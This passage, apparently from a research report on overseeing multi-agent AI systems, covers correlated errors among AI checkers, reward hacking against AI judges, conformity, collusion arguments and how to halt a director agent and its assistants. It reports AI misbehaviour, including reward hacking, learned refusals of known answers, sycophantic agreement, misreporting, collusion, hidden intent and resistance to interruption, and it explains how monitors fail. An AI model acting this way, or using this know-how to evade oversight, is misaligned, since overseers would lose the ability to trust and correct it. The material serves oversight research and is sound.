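Some of this correlation might come from items that are difficult for everyone. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main task. Even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

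None of the obvious adjustments helped much. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap on the main task, and the best stable method on any task closed 11%. A panel of one judge from each of the seven companies was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, slightly fewer than the full panel of nine. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (φ = 0.603).

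Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel of 32 models on the same kind of task. By the same formula, the panel was equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes, so going from nine judges to 32 brought no clear gain.

They also show that the answer depends on the panel's purpose. The formula counts only whether a judge was wrong, not which wrong label it chose. For reproducing how people's labels divided, for instance 60% for one label and 40% for another, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels. Doubling the panel to 64 would have added at most about 0.12 of a label. A panel may therefore be somewhat more useful for showing an auditor that a question is open than for settling it.

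Choosing panel members for variety helps a little. Li, Yu and Li took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and found that replacing one or two members with weaker, less similar models always raised accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A measure of the panels' diversity rose by 25% to 56%. They chose the replacements and measured the gain on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

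### Safety in numbers

The effective number describes the average of the votes. When a director relies on at least one checker noticing a problem, the relevant figure is instead the chance that all of them miss it.

Anchan and Sen use a simple model for this, called a common shock. With probability φ, all the checkers share a single outcome, right or wrong, and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. If each misses an error with probability e, the chance that all k miss it is

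φe + (1 − φ)eᵏ.

For two checkers, this reduces to the joint-error formula. With e = 10% and φ = 0.5, one checker misses 10% of errors, two checkers both miss 5.5%, and three all miss 5.05%. Even a hundred checkers would all miss 5%, because the term φe does not depend on the number of checkers, k. Under this model, nine checkers with φ = 0.44 all miss 4.4% of errors, while two independent checkers both miss only 1%. Counting the nine as worth two independent checkers can therefore be too generous when the danger is an error that every checker overlooks.

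The same floor applies to the claim in *Bureaucracy of AIs* that many AIs are safer than one. If each AI has a 1% chance of being faulty, as the post assumes, the chance that an AI and its nine inspectors are all faulty is practically zero if faults are independent, and 1% if all ten share one fault. At φ = 0.5 it is about 0.5%, and adding 90 more inspectors would not noticeably reduce it. Nobody has measured φ for this kind of fault, so the 0.5% figure only illustrates the formula.

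Using more agents does help against errors they don't share. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step puzzle without an error. Each step went to fresh agents, which voted until one answer was far enough ahead. The puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, has fixed rules, so most errors were presumably random. Voting on what the "rate" column means would help much less if most agents misread it in the same way.

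Instead of paying for extra checkers, a company could pay for one agent to think longer. Anchan and Sen compare the limits of the two options. Extra thinking reduces an agent's error rate until it levels off, while extra agents can reduce the group's error rate only as far as φe. With the figures above, ten agents could not get their error rate below 5%, so a single agent whose errors levelled off at 4% would do better. Their model also assumes that the group somehow recognises a correct answer whenever one member finds it, which favours the group.

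### Adding up many results

A director has to combine its assistants' results into one conclusion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this conclusion can be far too confident even when every result is sound by its own standards. They examine a plan to have AI agents do the research that makes later AI systems safe. The agents would produce many studies, and someone would combine them into an estimate of the probability that the next system is secretly pursuing goals of its own.

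Ten papers might each provide evidence that the next system is safe. If we treat the papers as independent, danger looks very unlikely. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is wrong, the danger is much greater than it appears.

Ten assistants each check one department's figures after a payroll migration, and all ten report that the new figures are right. Suppose an assistant would report this 90% of the time if the migration were sound and 30% of the time if it were faulty, and that both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. Each favourable report then triples the odds that the migration is sound. If the ten reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, which leaves about one chance in 59,000 that the migration is faulty.

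Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten assistants misread the "rate" column in the same way and would therefore report success whether or not the migration was sound. The probability of ten favourable reports is then 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1, or 41%, if the migration is sound, and 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1, or 10%, if it is faulty. The chance that the migration is faulty is now 19%, which differs from the earlier result only because the director allows for a shared error when interpreting the same reports.

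Bowkis and colleagues attribute shared errors to three sources. The agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and the research itself uses shared methods and assumptions. A director adds a fourth source because it wrote every assignment.

Comparing assistants' results two at a time may not reveal that their errors are connected. Suppose two assistants are each right half the time, independently of each other, and a third is wrong when exactly one of the first two is wrong, and right otherwise. Any pair of the three looks independent, but the first two results determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a payroll department changes how its database exports dates, every check that relied on those dates may fail together.

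Using fewer results would simplify the calculation. A director might ask an assistant to pick the three most important reports, but it would then depend on that assistant's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues see some promise in safety engineering methods that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast related events correctly, since that would measure the skill a director needs here.

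### A different model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether changing the reviewer's model helps find more errors. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (programs, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same Claude model and three models from other developers reviewed the work in a total of 900 sessions.

Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, together found 56.7%, a statistically significant improvement. But on the 29 pieces where both could be counted, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a significant difference. The gain may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

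Song's counts also allow an estimate of φ, the correlation between the two models' misses. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The estimated φ is about 0.31, so the second model's misses were only partly independent of the first's.

The better reviewer depended on the type of work. On programs, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on a score that combines finding planted errors with avoiding false reports. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 did much better, scoring 42.1% to Claude's 24.5%. Of the outside reviewers, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped least with Claude but also found the fewest errors, so low overlap alone does not make a reviewer useful.

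These results have limitations. Claude wrote both the work and the errors planted in it. Ordinary software matched the reviewers' reports to the planted errors, partly by comparing Korean keywords, and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so Claude may have received too little credit. The headline comparison also uses one of the more favourable of the possible pairings of sessions.

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) found a smaller benefit in a different kind of work. One agent installed and configured software, and another audited the result. Across ten applications, an auditor using a different model from the installing agent reported 2.1 more problems per application than one using the same model. Both found all the critical problems, and most of the additional ones were minor. In a medical laboratory system, the same-model auditor accepted the patient data as realistic.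 The other auditor opened the script that created the data and found that someone had typed it in, although comments in the script attributed it to health agencies. The paper does not report how many of the problems each auditor reported were false alarms.

A second model is therefore worth trying, particularly one at least as capable as the first. A company should measure φ on its own work, because the developer's name doesn't predict it well.

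### A fresh session

A new session removes the earlier conversation and costs little, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. In Song's experiment, Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, not a significant difference. Song had earlier reported a clear benefit, but that result relied on one of three rounds of testing. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, which confounds the comparison.

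Reviewing a second time in the same session lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly below that of a single fresh review. If a director must use the same model again, it should at least start a new session.

Separating the sessions may matter more when the checker would otherwise see the worker's reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues found that this reasoning biased the agent that decides whether a task is complete, so they give that agent screenshots instead. Gemini 3 Flash completed 14.0% of 200 long tasks with this check and 11.5% without it, a difference of about five tasks. They compared the whole check with no check, so the results do not isolate the effect of withholding the reasoning.

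### Fixed tests

A fixed test is a program that applies the same rule every time, no matter who did the work. It doesn't take conversation as input, so persuasion can't change its result. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes that a step should count as finished only when it passes such a test, called a gate, and that the worker should not have permission to change the gate.

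Separating the worker from the gate stops the worker from tampering with it, but the two may still share a mistake, especially if models wrote both.

Tests have faults too. When Bhardwaj and colleagues examined the gates in their own published collection, they found 47 that could pass anything, all in code that had already been reviewed. Some checked only that nothing was wrong, so an agent could pass by deleting its work. A payroll test that lists employees whose pay differs between the two systems would have this fault if it passed when the table was empty. Other gates relied on a value that the system under test had supplied. The payroll test would have this second fault if it compared total pay with a total written by the conversion script.

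After repairing the gates, the researchers tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the gates rejected every one. When the researchers introduced new kinds of damage without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work. A perfect score may only mean that the people who wrote the gate and the people who tested it thought of the same faults.

A director can safely combine a gate with a model's judgement by accepting work only when both approve. The model can then reject work that the gate passed but cannot approve work that the gate rejected, so at worst it adds false alarms. If the gate passes 23.3% of bad work and the model catches half of that, 11.7% gets through. If the model misses everything the gate misses, the figure stays at 23.3%. If either one could approve work alone, the model could let through bad work that the gate had rejected.

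### A person

People's errors appear to be less correlated than those of models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the sentence tasks were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. This probably overstates the independence of people's errors somewhat, because the calculation drew labels at random from the whole group of annotators, which hides any habit that one person repeats across items.

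It also concerns short sentences that most adults can judge. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why people may do worse with long technical work. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook. An agent may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In their example, a research agent tests whether another AI is scheming, but gives the test file a name that reveals the test to that AI. A reviewer who reads only the results might never look at the file's name.

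A person who reads only the director's summary depends on the same evidence as the director and may well reach the same wrong conclusion. The payroll auditor depends less on that evidence because she works in the department and can ask a colleague how the old software paid the hourly staff. The answer may not be in any file the agents could open.

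## When director and assistants have reasons to agree

A second model can help somewhat against a shared mistake, because it may read the "rate" column differently. It helps much less if the assistants have a reason to agree with the director. Suppose the first payroll assistant has found contracts showing that some of the figures are hourly, but still reports them all as monthly because the director has sent back every earlier report that raised a problem. The assistant already knows that some figures are hourly, so better evidence would not change its report. Assistants may agree to win the director's approval, as in this case, to match what other agents have already said, or to serve a goal that the agents share but their principal does not.

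### Work that looks right to the checker

Developers sometimes train one model on another model's verdicts, especially where they have no answer key. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias is anything the judge rewards other than quality, such as a confident tone. Training against such a score works roughly as follows.

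1. The assistant produces several versions of the same piece of work.
2. The checker scores each version. A careful report might earn 6 points for quality and none from bias. A worse report that announces "all 2,000 records reconciled" might earn 5 for quality and 2 from bias, so it wins by 7 to 6.
3. Training makes the assistant more likely to produce work like the winner.
4. Over many rounds the noise averages out, because it favours no particular kind of work. Quality and bias both continue to count, and a point of one is worth as much as a point of the other.
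5. The assistant improves whichever is easier to improve. If it is already near the limit of its ability, that will often be the bias.

Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to deceive. The same logic applies to Drexler's adviser, who can score better by being more persuasive.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems several times each and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 35% to 9%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the acceptance rate did not rise in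 the same way.

The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. One of these judges, a Gemma model, accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the training and 92% after. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three did, accepted 44% before and 65% after. Training the model against this panel made the problem worse.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by asking for answers without step-by-step reasoning. On a related set of problems where the model could reason normally and got 84% right, acceptance exceeded accuracy by only about nine percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on work the assistants mostly get wrong. In a repeat with a Gemma model, only three of five training runs showed the effect.

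A director can cause the same problem without training anything, by choosing among drafts. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and used the judge's approval to choose one. With a single program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap was 59 points, although the chosen programs passed their tests only slightly more often (29%, up from 27%).

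Prompts can also adapt to a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent open every rationale with a standard paragraph full of them. The score rose, but the rationales gained no substance. Repetition alone can have some effect too. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models agreed more with the person they were answering as they got more turns, feedback and chances to revise. Under pressure towards a false answer, their accuracy fell by 6.3 points on average. A payroll director that keeps asking for another revision may get agreement instead of a better script.

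Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before it uses the assistant's. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the result, and 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first, even though it could see the assistant's answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. On the coding problems, the same rule helped larger judges and slightly hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The rule also makes the director redo the assistant's work, and it needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't suit work such as a redundancy policy or a long report.

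### How a judge's doubts become an assistant's silence

A judge can also teach a model to withhold answers it could give correctly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". A right answer earned one point, a wrong one nothing, and "I don't know" half a point. One strict judge tended to reject answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 questions of this kind among the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

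After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so the knowledge was still there. They also set the verdicts on the 12 answers by hand, using a more lenient grader and changing nothing else. The refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected them all.

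Accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the problem, because the model refused less often on other subjects. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it either, because the judges shared the doubt.

These were short factual questions, and a payroll director does not retrain its assistants during a job. But if the director habitually rejected warnings about old column names and a developer trained future assistants on its verdicts, those assistants might stop giving such warnings. An auditor would then see fewer reported problems and could mistake the drop for progress.

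### Going along with the group

Agents also conform to one another when nobody rewards them for it. The usual comparison is Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of the critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as its human baseline. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 models first answered alone and then were told that several other models all disagreed. They gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions where they had to recall a fact without options.

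Agreement among peers may cause more errors than it corrects. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found in a regression analysis that unanimous wrong peers had about five times as much effect on models that started out right as unanimous correct peers had on models that started out wrong.

A director is in a similar position when several assistants report to it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested this with 118 real submissions to a machine learning conference. An AI acting as area chair read each paper, its four reviews and its authors' response, then recommended a decision. A second AI, acting as program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, then decided. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision. The fourth argued for it and cited details from the paper.

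Across eight models, the program chair sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases, from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of these chairs would have reached the same decision from the paper alone. After allowing for that, the reviews accounted for about 17 percentage points on average, with 47 for GLM-5.3 and none for Claude Opus 5. Removing the numerical scores made almost no difference, so the chairs were responding to the reviews' arguments and not just the scores.

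Suppose three payroll assistants each write one line saying that the "rate" column is monthly, and a fourth quotes two contracts that prove it isn't. The director should rely on the contracts, but judging by these results, some directors would accept the majority's answer.

When Xie and colleagues told the chairs to decide independently and to override recommendations that only tallied votes, the chairs followed the vague majority in 28% of cases, no more often than their own reading of the paper would have led them to. But they also became less willing to follow a well-argued majority, agreeing with it 91% of the time instead of 99%. In a separate test, conformity was much weaker because AI judges writing court rulings could look up the correct fact in the record. They repeated a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings.

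### Why Drexler thinks collusion is fragile

AIs collude when they coordinate to deceive their principal in pursuit of a goal the principal does not share. A long-standing objection to using one AI to check another is that sufficiently capable systems would always collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler restates an argument from his 2019 report that they would not necessarily do so. He considers very capable question-answering systems that might have goals of their own, and asks when joining others in deceiving people would be a losing strategy even for a selfish system.

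A deception fails if a single participant exposes it, so a system that considers colluding must expect all the others to join in. A designer can make such full cooperation unlikely by using many systems with different training and assigning some of them to find fault with the rest. If each of 20 critics independently has a 10% chance of exposing a false answer, the deception survives 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). It survives 90% of the time if the 20 critics are copies that all make the same decision.

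Drexler lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion, and he considers them practical. A director whose assistants run on the same model meets only some of them.

| Condition | A director and assistants that are copies of one model |
|---|---|
| Many actors, all of whom must join | There may be many copies, but they may decide as one |
| One defector is enough to expose the plan | Only if an assistant can reach the auditor without going through the director |
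| Different histories and opposed objectives | The training is the same; a prompt can assign an opposed task |
| Few channels for communication | The assistants cannot message one another in a strict hub layout, but the director sees every message |
| One-off decisions with little view of others' actions | Possible for an assistant created for one task; the director makes a long series of decisions |
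| No shared knowledge of the situation | An assistant may see only its sub-task, but the copies know the same things about how such systems work |

The layout helps with communication and the assistants' short lives. It helps least with shared history, which a developer can change only by using different models. The earlier measurements of shared errors suggest that even different models are more alike than their names imply, although nobody has shown that models that make similar mistakes also have similar aims.

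In discussion of the argument, Drexler accepted that a designer should, for some purposes, treat several copies as a single source of information, and that many roles, such as designer and tester, call for systems that are not copies. He also suggested rerunning a copy from a saved state with altered inputs, which would make some kinds of deception risky for the copy.

### The critics' reply

Removing private channels may not prevent collusion. According to *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying*, very capable AIs could conspire without exchanging a message. Each would know how the others reason, and would conclude that if it decided to conspire and share the gains fairly, the others would too. The argument applies best to copies, since a copy has an excellent model of how another copy thinks. By contrast, Drexler expects diverse systems to infer that others unlike themselves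 exist, some of them in adversarial roles, and that colluding would be risky.

Critics also point out that giving two AIs opposed tasks does not necessarily give them opposed goals. Even AIs with quite different goals can both gain from a deal, unless those goals directly conflict. The same problem arises in ordinary work. If a developer rewards the worker and the checker for each finished payroll job, both benefit when the checker lets a bad script through. Rewarding the checker for each error it finds would oppose their interests, but the checker might then report trivial errors.

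Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, so finding one that would not doesn't refute him. His critics answer that a designer has to rely on a particular arrangement, and that nobody knows how to stop copies from colluding. Both points are fair. Diversity, limited communication channels and opposed tasks make collusion harder but not impossible, and a director with a handful of its own copies is close to the worst case for Drexler's argument. No experiment has yet addressed whether systems far more capable than people would find a way to coordinate despite such measures.

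### Supervisors that follow one another

A company might respond by adding a supervisor above the director. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) warn that supervising models are built on much the same foundations as the agents they monitor and can inherit their biases. If several supervisors start to align with one another's judgements, they can all fail together through collusion or correlated error. The researchers recommend varied signals, several ways of observing the agents, and separate authority for each supervisor.

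The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the conference test provides some support. The program chair had all the information the area chair had, yet its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Even when instructed to override bad recommendations, it agreed in 891 of 939 cases. A second level that reads the first level's conclusion before deciding may add very little.

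Bisconti and colleagues also stress that agents can come to share a goal without planning to. They cite market simulations in which separately aligned agents ended up coordinating to their own advantage, at the expense of competition. In a director-assistant system, the shared goal could be something as ordinary as minimizing disagreement.

### A director with the wrong aim

Suppose the payroll director aims to close the job quickly, whether or not the pay is right. Its decision log would show most of its actions: the assignments it made, the results it accepted, the 50 records it chose for the test and its request for access to the live system. If the software also records which files each agent opens, an auditor could see that the director never opened the report from the one assistant that disagreed. Xie and colleagues designed their test so that a chair who ignored the minority review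 would leave a different trace from one who read and dismissed it.

The log would not show why the director picked those 50 records. The stated reason might be "representative sample" even if all 50 belonged to salaried staff. The log would also have no entry for a test the director never ordered or an option the director never gave the manager. Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring the "intent-opacity rate", the share of outputs whose rationale nobody can reconstruct from the logs, but they give no figures.

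Warnings can also disappear when the director summarizes an assistant's report. In a third test by Xie and colleagues, witnesses at a parliamentary inquiry stated two limitations on each key claim, and the AI chairing the inquiry wrote a report on their evidence. Depending on the model, the report omitted both limitations for 20% to 65% of the claims it cited. An auditor could find the missing limitations only in the witnesses' statements.

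A careless director with the right aim could leave the same log entries. Auditors can learn more by changing the director's inputs than by reading its reasons. If the director approves the mapping just as readily after they swap in contracts that contradict it, the director was not relying on the contracts, even if it wrote in the log that it was.

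## How people can halt the director and everything below it

An auditor can stop the director before investigating whether it made a careless mistake or has the wrong goal. To do that, she has to stop everything the director started, which means shutting down assistants that are still running, cancelling queued messages, and revoking permissions that outlast the program that received them.

### Why stopping the director is not enough

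Suppose the third assistant is writing to the live payroll system and has reached record 1,200 when the auditor notices wrong pay in some of the new records. She closes the director's session. But the assistant is a separate program that already has its instructions and its own database login, so it converts the other 800 records and then reports to a director that is no longer running.

An operator could rely on the director to signal its assistants to shut down when it is shut down itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this control recursive shutdown. But the director cannot send the signal if it has crashed, and might not send it if it has the wrong aim. The halt should therefore go through ordinary software outside the director that lists all running assistants and controls their permissions. As a backstop, the same framework gives each agent a time limit,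 so that assistants left running without a director still stop.

Common agent software offers little help with halting these systems. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols. Google's A2A protocol lets an operator cancel tasks one at a time but has no command to cancel them all. Under the Model Context Protocol, the program that receives a cancel request may ignore it.

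Zhan and colleagues also measured what keeps running after a partial stop. In their smart-home service, a planning agent issued a device schedule with one wrong entry, and an assistant answered users and switched a lamp. A third agent ran two other devices without reading the schedule. When the alert came late, the assistant had already read the wrong entry, so blocking only the planner's output let through an average of 13 wrong lamp commands, as many as with no intervention. Stopping the assistant as well prevented all 13. Blocking every device command also prevented them, but it disabled the third agent, which was working correctly.

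Clearing the queue of pending commands would not have helped much either. In the researchers' other test jobs, only one of 76 preventable harmful actions was already in the queue when the alert came. The rest would have come from work that had not yet run.

One system, tested by its developers, records what each agent has read and stops only the agents that bad data has reached. It preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that let nothing harmful through. But it depends on a central record keeping up with events. In a stress test with 63 agents, the record fell tens of seconds behind, and harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. For a job with four assistants, stopping everything is simpler and probably safer.

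### The sequence

A full halt of the payroll migration might go as follows.

1. The auditor presses a stop button. The request goes to the control software, which records the time, her name and her reason.

2. The software refuses all new assignments, including automatic retries. Otherwise the director might treat a stopped assistant as a failed one and start a replacement.

3. The payroll database stops accepting the logins of the director and all four assistants. This comes before stopping the programs, because a program that keeps running without permissions can do little damage.

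4. The software ends each assistant's program and checks that it has ended. An assistant that does not respond stays on the list as "unknown".

5. Someone deals with half-finished actions. The database can cancel a partly written record, but nobody can recall an email or a completed bank transfer. For each action under way at the halt, the software checks the destination system to see whether it took effect, since an assistant's own report may be wrong.

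6. The software saves the decision log, the plan, the assistants' conversations and the list of converted records. It does this before anyone restarts or deletes anything.

7. A person decides whether to resume, undo or abandon the job. She can have the script corrected and continue from record 1,201, or remove the 1,200 new records and pay everyone from the old system. If she abandons the job where it stands, someone still has to settle which system pays whom.

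Resuming after a halt can repeat actions that were already completed. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, restarts an interrupted step from its beginning. If the step had paid a one-off bonus before pausing for approval, it would pay the bonus again. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it. The database can also prevent repeat payments by giving each payment a unique number and rejecting duplicates.

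### When the software reports a stop too early

Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small fixed programs instead of AI models, so that any failure would come from the framework. Five of the six can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, a second action from the same step went ahead during the pause, so clicking "reject" came too late to prevent it. All six could also report a run as cancelled and then let one of its actions take effect.

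This problem may be uncommon in everyday use. On tasks written to make it possible, GPT-4o, the most affected model in the main comparison, combined a sensitive action with another in 14% of runs. When Khan connected live models to an unmodified framework, an action got past the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer service tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time.

Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. The gate blocked all the failures measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. It cannot stop an action that reaches the database by another route.

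A report that an agent has been stopped is more likely to be false when the agent's work crosses company boundaries. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and detects that the agent's program has exited. However, another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker there can still act on it. The paper therefore requires the principal's system to stop issuing authority, and each system where an action could take effect to start refusing requests made under the old authority.

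In Zhu and Wang's scripted tests, a late action got through after a cancellation alone and after a stop to new authority alone, but not when both measures were in place. The tests used no outside providers, so they check the logic but not how reliably it works in practice. Zhu and Wang also require an answer of "indeterminate" when evidence is missing. If the payroll database does not reply, the auditor should see "indeterminate" rather than a green tick.

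### The arithmetic of delay

If four assistants each take 20 actions a minute and nobody notices a problem for ten minutes, they take 800 actions in that time.

Engineers can limit the overrun by making permissions expire. Suppose each assistant's permissions expire after one minute unless the control software renews them. Once renewals stop, the four assistants can take at most 80 more actions, even if no halt message reaches them. With a ten-second limit they could take about 13, but the software would have to renew permissions six times as often, and a short network fault could stop the whole job.

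The overrun falls from 800 to 80 only if renewal depends on something that detects the problem. If a timer renews every permission automatically, the assistants take 800 actions before anyone notices and up to 80 afterwards. If a check before each renewal has an independent 50% chance of catching the problem each minute, the average overrun is at most 160 actions. A check that misinterprets the "rate" column in the same way as the director would renew the permissions indefinitely.

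For the same reason, the payroll company would need renewals to come from outside the director. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which an agent keeps its authority only while its parent regularly proves that it is still running. This limits how long assistants can act after a director crashes, but a director that is working steadily on the wrong plan can still prove every minute that it is running.

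### Expiry and revocation together

A permission expires automatically, but to end it sooner a person has to revoke it, and the revocation has to reach whoever enforces the permission. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines expiry and revocation in one rule. An agent may act for a person only if she is its registered owner, she has delegated the relevant permission to it, the delegation has started and has not expired, and she has not revoked it.

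They prove that a digital wallet applying this rule carries out exactly the actions that meet all four conditions. The proof assumes that the wallet runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers, of which fewer than a third are faulty. A revocation takes effect only once the ledger has finalised it, so the agent may still act until then. The researchers suggest delaying important actions for longer than finalisation takes. An ordinary payroll database could similarly hold each batch of changes until any revocation has had time to arrive.

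The connection may also fail when someone wants to halt the system. Under *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), software refuses all high-consequence actions if it cannot obtain up-to-date revocation information. The payroll assistants, for example, could then still read records but not change them.

Revocation becomes harder when an assistant works for more than one principal. If the mapping assistant also does a separate job for the personnel department, deleting it would stop that job too. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link in the delegation network without affecting authority granted through another link. Zhu and Wang add that the assistant must switch explicitly to the other authority, or it could finish the halted payroll work under the personnel department's permission.

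### Who should trigger a halt

Anyone can press the red button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Even so, people may not press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident near Boston in which riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. A payroll error is much harder to see, and fewer people would know they were allowed to act.

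Perez also had two language models classify reports of AI harm. The models found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of economic and informational harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional means.

A company could reasonably let many people and programs trigger a halt but only a few people end one. The auditor, a payroll clerk and an automatic spending limit could all stop the migration. An assistant could too, as long as its request does not go through the director. Having more triggers makes mistaken halts more likely, but they do little more than delay the work while the script is still running on the test copy.

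People cannot watch 80 actions a minute, so a company might also have an AI supervisor watch them. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested five such supervisors on recorded runs from a simulated online shop, where worker agents handled tasks such as refunds for late deliveries. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the supervisors did not know which. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with another, but could make only one replacement per run.

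The researchers then restored the shop to that moment and had the same worker continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own. The net damage prevented is the difference between the two success rates, minus five percentage points for each interruption.

| Supervisor | Net damage prevented (points) | Failing runs interrupted (of 62) | False alarms (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
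| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 62 | 3 |

The supervisors interrupted nearly every failing run, a far better result than the code reviewers achieved on finished work. But the margins of error are about nine points either way, and only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors were statistically significant. All the failing runs also came from small worker models.

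Explaining a failure afterwards proved to be a different skill from supervising live. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.2 percentage points when it saw each whole run and knew that it had failed, but by 30.6 points when it supervised live. It tended to intervene early and make the worker read something, but the worker could then repeat its mistake. Early intervention might work better as a halt, since a halted worker does not continue.

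None of the supervisors actually halted a run, so their false alarms did almost no harm in the test. The worker usually finished the job anyway, whereas a halt would have stopped good work. False alarms would also be more common in ordinary use, where most jobs go well. If 50 of 1,000 jobs were failing, a supervisor with Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates would halt about 48 of them and 76 good ones. With GPT-6 Luna's rates, it would halt all 50 and about 304 good ones. These rates are rough because they rest on only 25 successful runs, but they are a reason to let the supervisor pause a job and call a person rather than abandon the job.

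### Whether a director would resist

A system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions, because an interrupted task earns less. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a robot that earns more for fetching boxes from outdoors than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person switches it off and carries it inside. Half of its trips end this way, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

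They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether it does depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods both add the immediate reward, r, to a discounted estimate, Q, of what follows:

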